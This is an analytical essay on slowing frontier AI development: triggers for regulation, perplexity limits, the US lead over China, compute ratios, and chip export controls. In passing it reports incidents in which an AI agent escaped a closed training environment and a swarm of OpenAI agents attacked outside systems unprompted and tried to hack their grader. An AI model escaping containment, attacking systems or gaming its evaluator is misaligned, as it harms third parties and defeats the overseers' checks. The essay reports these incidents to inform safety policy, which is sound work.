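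A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by *MIT Technology Review* that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

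By contrast, according to the same report, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson, writing about METR's findings, concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than expected, but is less sure that it would lead to runaway progress. Runaway progress would require AI progress to yield enough extra research to produce still faster progress, even without more compute. A doubling of speed would rule out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments was already holding research back, but the shortage could still slow research later. A government could therefore have little time before AI research is fully automated, but a good deal more before superintelligence.

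In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the timing depends on AI's abilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense.

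Their argument is persuasive for effects that require many organisations to adopt AI, such as changes in employment or medicine, because officials could watch these happen and adjust. It is much less reassuring about dangers that come from inside a developer or from a single user. A frontier company can put its own new model to work on research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise, and a criminal with a capable model does not need institutions to adapt. The three writers take automated research seriously but do not assume it leads to superintelligence. Whether governments have years or months depends partly on the danger, and for automated research I would not count on slow institutions to give governments years.

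### What should set off a response

Governments can agree in advance on what would make them act, even if they disagree about how much time is left. The trigger could be a date, an amount of compute, a test result or a degree of research automation.

A date is the simplest trigger because it requires no measurements and companies can't manipulate it. But it doesn't account for how fast AI advances in the meantime. Over the two years before a rule took effect, models' time horizons would grow about 100-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months, but only tenfold if they doubled every 7.2 months. A date therefore works better for forcing officials to review a policy than for deciding when a model is dangerous.

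Compute is the only one of the four that a regulator can check before a model exists, because a developer first has to assemble the chips and plan the training run. For Barnett's purposes, this advantage is decisive. But the compute needed for a given ability falls steadily, so a compute trigger has to come with a way to lower its threshold.

Tests measure something closer to the danger, but they require a trained model, and by Barnett's reasoning the training may be the irreversible step. Tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, tasks hard enough for the next year's models would need about ten times as many hours. Results near the limit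 of a test are also imprecise. METR's 12-hour estimate for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not have shown whether the model had passed a legal threshold of 24 hours.

A trigger based on research automation would address the development that worries Barnett most, but companies hold the evidence needed to apply it and have reasons to keep it secret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A government inspector might see the missing material, but would still have to interpret it. METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. An inspector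 would also have to separate the speed-up due to AI from that due to more staff, more chips or an unusually productive new idea.

Without an agreed trigger, a government will probably wait for an accident before it acts. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost". An accident gets more attention than a graph, but a government that waits for one is relying on the first serious accident being survivable.

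### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another kind of trigger. Frontier models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well they do it. For a passage of *N* tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score zero. Engineers also call this quantity pretraining loss.

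In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not say where the first limit should be.

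overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's scores. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. That is an awkward admission for a safety limit. The score can tell a regulator that something new is likely, but not whether it will be a cure or a weapon.

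Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who made this point but doubted whether perplexity was the right measure for pacing. Perplexity's greatest weakness is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, a perplexity limit would have registered almost none of this progress.

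Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so gains that now take a year would take about 23 months (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov is not sure the result applies to them, especially since companies held to a limit would put more effort into the methods it does not cover.

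Scores are also difficult to compare across companies because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 0.62 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but developers would still need a common set of test passages that none of them had trained on.

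Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, with the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because the limit could change how companies build AI without making AI much less capable. Perplexity looks useful as one of several warning signs but too narrow to be the only limit.

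Any trigger also has to go off early enough for the response to take effect. Suppose officials decide that a model becomes too dangerous at a time horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours, and that they need 18 months to get a law into force. At METR's rate, they would have to start when horizons reached about five hours, around January 2026 by Cotra's figures. If the law and the inspectors were already in place and officials needed only three months to act, they could wait until horizons reached about 95 hours.

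## Measuring a country's lead and the delay it can afford

A government that slows its own companies uses up some of its lead, so it has to know how large the lead is. "Ahead" can mean that a country's best models are better, that it owns more compute, that its researchers make faster progress, or that its businesses and armed forces get more out of AI. The US clearly has better models and more compute than China. The size of its advantage in research speed is an estimate, and its advantage in everyday use is disputed.

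### The gap between the best models

The model gap is the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's. An evaluator tests a new Chinese model, finds the first American model that did about as well, and counts the months between the two releases. In May 2026, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for a newer Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of ability. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) started an online discussion of the gap, in which a reader gave the index score of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October.

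| Chinese model | What the evaluator measured | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (tested May 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | Leading models | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Epoch AI's index | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | About 6 months |

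Informed observers give similar figures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated a lead of about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

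The size of a measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. CAISI reports overall ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Converted roughly to that scale, the gap is about 36 points on GPQA Diamond and 300 on PortBench. GPQA Diamond is too easy to separate the best models, and developers may have trained on its questions. PortBench deserves more weight because developers cannot have trained on it.

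Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, the month GLM-5.2 came out. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3% by October. Yet Epoch AI's index still showed a gap of about six months that October. As both countries' models approach full marks on a test, the difference in their scores has to shrink, even if the follower remains just as many months behind.

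Measuring a lead in months also has a drawback, because the amount of progress in a month varies. If the time horizons that METR measures double every 7.2 months, a six-month lead means horizons 1.8 times as long. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lead means horizons 3.2 times as long. Release dates also leave out unreleased models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) mentions that OpenAI canceled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. A comparison of public models would leave out the canceled model, although OpenAI may still have it.

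### Counting compute

The compute ratio is one country's AI computing power divided by another's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage at about 10 to 1 in November 2025. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, put it at about 9 to 1, and Wang gave roughly 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

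These figures come from different dates, but different definitions could also explain much of the spread. Astral Codex Ten compares total operations, which credits a chip with its full arithmetic speed even if slow memory prevents it from reaching that speed. An analyst also has to decide whether a chip belongs to the country where it stands or to the company that uses it, and how many smuggled chips to add. China's total is small, so small corrections to it change the ratio a lot. Suppose the US has 90 units of compute and China has 10. If Chinese companies rent three of the American units, counting those units as Chinese lowers the ratio from 9:1 to 6.7:1. A correction of 3% of the combined total would be enough to bring Parrack's figure close to Wang's.

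The ratio is also a poor guide to the gap between the countries' models. RAND points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a model that comes close to the best American ones. But the shortage means China can try fewer approaches, support fewer leading companies, run less AI in its economy, and sell fewer AI services and chips abroad.

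### From compute to research speed

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some steps have to wait for others, so speed grows more slowly than compute. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power *α*, then

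*α* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

That is close to a square root, so a company needs about four times the compute to double its speed. It also means that the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% (1/3.5) of its own compute.

Nobody measures research speed directly, and this estimate doesn't fit well with how the gap between American and Chinese models has changed. If American companies progressed 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, the lead would grow by about 0.9 months every month, or nearly 11 months a year. Instead it has stayed about the same or shrunk. The estimate may be too high, or Chinese developers may make up the difference by copying. A third possibility, which fits Parrack's argument, is that compute has only recently begun to speed up research much, because AI systems have only recently become good at research.

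### Use, and RAND's five races

Spending gives a rough idea of how widely a country can use AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But data center spending doesn't measure how much a country gains from the AI it can run.

Cheaper models can spread even if they are worse. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use open Chinese models, though much of this use is hard to track. The report's foreword compares these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap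 and worked. The comparison partly serves to support the committee's own recommendations, but it shows how a supplier with second-best technology can become hard to replace.

Military use is harder to measure because governments keep most of it secret. Parrack uses compute as a proxy and estimates that the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to set several AI defenders against every AI attacker. That assumes the armed forces could get commercial chips and would have useful work for all those systems.

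In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on earlier work that divides the AI competition between countries into five races. In the first four, countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global AI market, and apply AI in the military and intelligence services. The fifth is to avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large disaster. Jackson separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it, and argues that whoever accumulates the most benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, wins the marathon.

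A country that gets advanced AI later could still come out ahead. Suppose one country gets it first and has a net gain of 10 units a year. Another gets it six months later but handles accidents better and has a net gain of 12 units a year. The second country's total gain matches the first's three years after the first country started, and stays ahead from then on. If the delay were one year, catching up would take until six years after the first country started.

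Jackson expects accidents to be common. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the safety devices are, and companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing agents. Jackson's argument applies to the wide range of futures in which AI is very useful and sometimes harmful. It has little force if superintelligence gives the first country to build it complete control, because no long competition would follow.

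### The atomic monopoly

The US has misjudged the length of a technological lead before. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build one. A CIA memorandum dated September 20, 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, on August 29. But in 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years.

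Spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, had given the Soviets detailed plans, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of an American one. Groves had also counted too heavily on a shortage of uranium. An estimate based on a rival's own science and materials can therefore be badly wrong if the rival is copying or finds another supply. American officials know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about the Soviet bomb, since they can download and test many of the best Chinese models. But those tests measure today's gap, and officials still have to forecast how quickly China would close it during an American slowdown.

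### Amodei's case for using the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI's abilities after two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

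Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that now worries researchers. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

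Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. By then, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls on chips while talking to China about safety.

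The September essay argues that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the US keep its lead. The commercial claim is plausible if the rule binds every American competitor, though it is also convenient for the head of a company that would otherwise have to slow down alone. The claim about the US lead is less certain, because the rule would not directly slow Chinese companies. Whether the US could delay by Amodei's year or two and stay ahead depends on how large its lead is and how quickly China would close it.

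### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, counted in months of the rival's progress, and slows to a fraction *s* of the rival's speed. The gap then closes by 1 − *s* months every month, so the rival catches up after

*T* = *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| Leader's speed compared with the rival's | 4-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 8-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
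| Half | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters | 16 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| Nine-tenths | 40 months | 60 months | 80 months |

If two countries normally move at the same speed, the leader can delay reaching any given level of AI by at most *L* without falling behind, however it spreads out the slowdown. In 12 months at half speed, for example, it still makes six months' worth of progress, so it is delayed by at most six months, the same as with a complete six-month stop. The gentler slowdown may still be more useful, because safety researchers get newer models to study along the way.

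The sum is more favorable if the leader is normally faster. If its full speed is *v* times the rival's, the delay it can buy is

*D* = *L*(1 − *s*/*v*)/(1 − *s*) months.

If *v* is 1.9, as Parrack estimates, a country with a six-month lead can gain a delay of 8.8 months by slowing to half its rival's speed. American companies would have to move at about 68% of Chinese speed for 19 months to get Amodei's extra year, or at 86% for 44 months to get two extra years.

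All these figures assume that the government uses up its whole lead. A government that wants to finish two months ahead has to subtract two months from *L*, so with a six-month lead it can run at half speed for eight months instead of 12.

### Whether the US can afford to slow down

Parrack accepts the safety reasons for pacing, asks only whether it would endanger the US, and concludes that it probably would not, because the American advantage in compute is worth years while the advantage in research is worth only a few months. An American company that used 29% of its compute to match its Chinese counterpart could use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice its counterpart's research compute, it would still progress about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule, and its lead would grow.

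The US would also have far more compute left over for the everyday running of AI. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left over as China. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier company might have avoided some of those losses. This is a good reason to think that the first few weeks of caution would cause little net delay. But the time saved would not offset a delay of a year or two unless accidents caused much longer setbacks than they have so far.

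Parrack raises three objections to this argument. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies, as competitors, could not. Suppose the US has nine times as much compute as China, and the largest American company holds a quarter of it. That company alone would still have 2.25 times as much compute as all of China, and by the square-root rule its research would be about 1.5 times as fast. It would need 44% of its compute to keep pace, instead of 29%. Pooling by China would hurt the US, but not disastrously, and if China put every chip into research, it would have none left to run AI for anyone.

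Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. If the Chinese company doubled its compute, the American advantage in speed would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. The AI Futures Project expects that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be behind the cutting edge in 2027 and 2028, partly because only one company, in the Netherlands, has built the most advanced lithography machines. A one-year slowdown is therefore fairly safe in this respect, but a five-year slowdown would give China much more time to build or buy what it lacks.

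The hardest objection to answer is that the US might lose its lead by accident and never recover it. A government that believed it was eight months ahead, but was really four months ahead, would expect its lead to last 16 months at half speed and would lose it after eight. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who argues that a country could always build more missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, whereas a country with better AI keeps improving faster than its rivals can. Parrack's estimate suggests the US could catch up, since a company that is one month behind and 1.9 times as fast draws level in just over a month. But the estimate assumes equally capable models. If a slightly better model speeds up research more than having 3.5 times the compute does, then Brose is right.

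The US has had better models for years and its lead has not grown, which so far is evidence against Brose's view. But that record may be a poor guide, because AI has contributed heavily to research only since about the summer. A cautious government could slow down while AI's contribution to research is still modest, test Chinese models every month, and decide in advance what gap would make it speed up again.

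How long a country's lead lasts when it slows its AI research depends heavily on how fast it normally does research compared with its rival. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that auditors verify how each company uses its compute, and that companies cap the share they use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% for this. By the square-root rule, a 15% cap would roughly halve its research speed. If American companies are normally 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, they would still move at about 90% of Chinese speed under the cap, and a six-month lead would last about five years. If the two countries are normally equally fast, the lead would last less than a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay runaway automated research by about a year. They do not think that is enough time to make AI safe, and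 want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

### What copying does to the calculation

The formula for *T* treats the rival's speed as fixed, but in Gan's model part of that speed comes from the leader's work. Copying can shorten a lead if it adds to the rival's speed in the formula, or make the lead last longer if that speed already includes it.

Suppose the US slows to half speed and China finds new ways to copy, closing an extra 10% of the remaining gap each month on top of its usual progress. A six-month lead would then last about 7.9 months instead of 12. Theft would close the gap even faster. Parrack doubts that American companies are on course to protect themselves against a determined state, and regards a lead that a rival can steal overnight as more or less illusory. Pacing would give companies time to improve their security, but until they did, the US would be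 relying on its lead while it was easiest to steal.

Copying that already helps China has the opposite effect, as the AI Futures Project points out, because China has less to copy when American companies slow down. If half of China's present speed comes from copying, and that half shrinks in proportion to the US lead, the US would still be about 2.2 months ahead after American companies had spent 12 months at half speed. The simple formula predicts no lead by then.

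In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want analysts to estimate what the gap would become if the US slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from the US through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, spying, returning researchers and help from American models. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because it probably has a large effect and companies could do a good deal to limit it. The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Both judgments are plausible, but neither estimates the pace Chinese developers could sustain without American help, which the calculation requires.

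### Matching a safety plan to the time available

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. The post describes four situations and sorts safety plans by how much political support there is and how much time that support provides.

- **Plan A.** Governments want a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race. Development could slow down for something like ten years, with heavy investment in safety and security.
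- **Plan B.** The US government treats a longer lead as one of its top security priorities, though perhaps not because of alignment. Developers might get one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C.** The government does little, but the leading company is willing to use up most of its own lead, perhaps two to nine months.
- **Plan D.** The leading company does not take the danger very seriously and gives up almost no time. A few dozen employees at most work on the problem, with a small share of the company's compute.

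This sorting helps show whose lead each plan can use. Under Plan C, a careful company can use only its own lead over its American competitors, not the US lead of roughly six months over China. Abu Baker thinks an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be enough for a pause of about a month, even without China's participation. By the formula, a complete stop of one month would use up one month of a six-month lead. Amodei's delay of a year or two falls under Plan B and needs the government's involvement. Plan A's ten-year delay is longer than any lead the US has had, so it requires China's agreement.

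The plans can also follow one another. The AI Futures Project describes a "domestic-first" version of Plan A in which American companies slow down before any agreement with China. This is close to what Larsen and Dean have in mind for their year. The US would be worse off if the year ended with its lead gone and no agreement, so a government choosing this route should begin negotiations at the start of the slowdown, while it still has something to offer.

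### Whether better models bring lasting power

These calculations assume that a lead in models is worth protecting. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but says the grave danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the US would still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes the idea that the first to reach human-level AI wins, because it makes the rivalry look zero-sum.

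China may also be aiming for something other than the most capable model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers, short of chips and encouraged by Beijing's policies, compete in other ways. Astral Codex Ten divides the contest into compute, models and applications, and expects applications to matter more as AI spreads into manufacturing and weapons. A country could lose its lead in models for a few months and still be ahead in compute or applications.

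The critics are right that a few months' lead in models is unlikely by itself to decide which country is more powerful, at least while progress is gradual. The case for protecting the lead is stronger when it has a specific use. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to engage seriously on AI safety if the US has kept its advantage in compute, which would make the lead useful in negotiations. That is reasonable, although a rival that believes it is falling behind may also refuse limits that would keep it behind.

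Cybersecurity is the clearest example. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The model gap is roughly how long a bank or a power company has to find and fix its weaknesses with the best American models before anyone can download a model that is as good at exploiting them.

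## Keeping the lead: chips, rented computing and copied models

China can narrow the American lead in seven ways. Its companies can buy American chips legally, smuggle them, rent them in other countries, or use chips made in China. They can also copy American models through distillation, use stolen weights and research secrets, or download what American companies publish. US policy has focused on the first four, which supply compute.

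### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China versions that fell just outside the limits. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further, setting up worldwide licensing for chips and adding a control on exporting the weights of certain closed models.

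The Trump administration loosened some controls and tightened others. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and lifted that restriction in July. In May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, but suspended it within weeks. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

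Throughout this period, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could legally rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion that providing computing over the internet is not an export. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, but its interim final rule of November 2026 closes most of that route.

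According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Networked data centers count as one, and a foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

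Some gaps remain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its arithmetic speed. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report, cites Institute for Progress estimates that China has access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total.

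Any such total is rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at an earlier date at about 2.8 million, both by counting chips and by estimating how much compute Chinese users need. The agreement is encouraging, but the newsletter claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because information about renting and smuggling is lacking.

Legal chip sales are the easiest leak for the US to stop, because the seller has to apply for a licence. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January policy could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s. If exports reached that legal maximum, the chips would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026.

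Another Institute for Progress analysis finds that with no chip exports and no smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how the analyst rates the arithmetic performance of newer chips. The ratio of total compute would change more slowly, because both countries keep their older chips.

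Beijing has also held back these sales. It restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed the exports again. Morales, in *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, described H200s waiting at the Chinese border in early 2026.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute at the time. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, allows for false allegations, and scales up for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimates sales inside China from the number of vendors and the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000.

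Both methods depend on guesses about what investigators have missed. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%, and the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. Two alleged schemes, one involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations. If either turns out to be much smaller than alleged, the first estimate falls sharply.

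Trade records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, find that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. They conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, and the chips would provide more computing power than that if many of them are newer. This figure is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis estimate covers a later period and relies partly on private data.

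A government can blacklist the companies involved, inspect data centers and require sellers to check where their chips end up. All of these take staff, and none recovers chips already in China.

Renting is growing faster than China's other sources of compute combined. ServerNews reports October estimates that rented compute will rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. China would have 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 8.8 million if the November rule stopped all renting. Chinese research would then be about 17% slower, by the square-root rule for research speed. The effect on frontier models could be larger, because Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

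These figures are uncertain too. In May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggested that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute, while the October estimates imply about 28%. The US could replace much of this guesswork by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers use.

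### China's own chips

The US can slow Chinese chip production only indirectly, by denying factories the machines, parts and memory they need. It depends on allies for this, because foreign companies make much of the equipment.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030 but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind.

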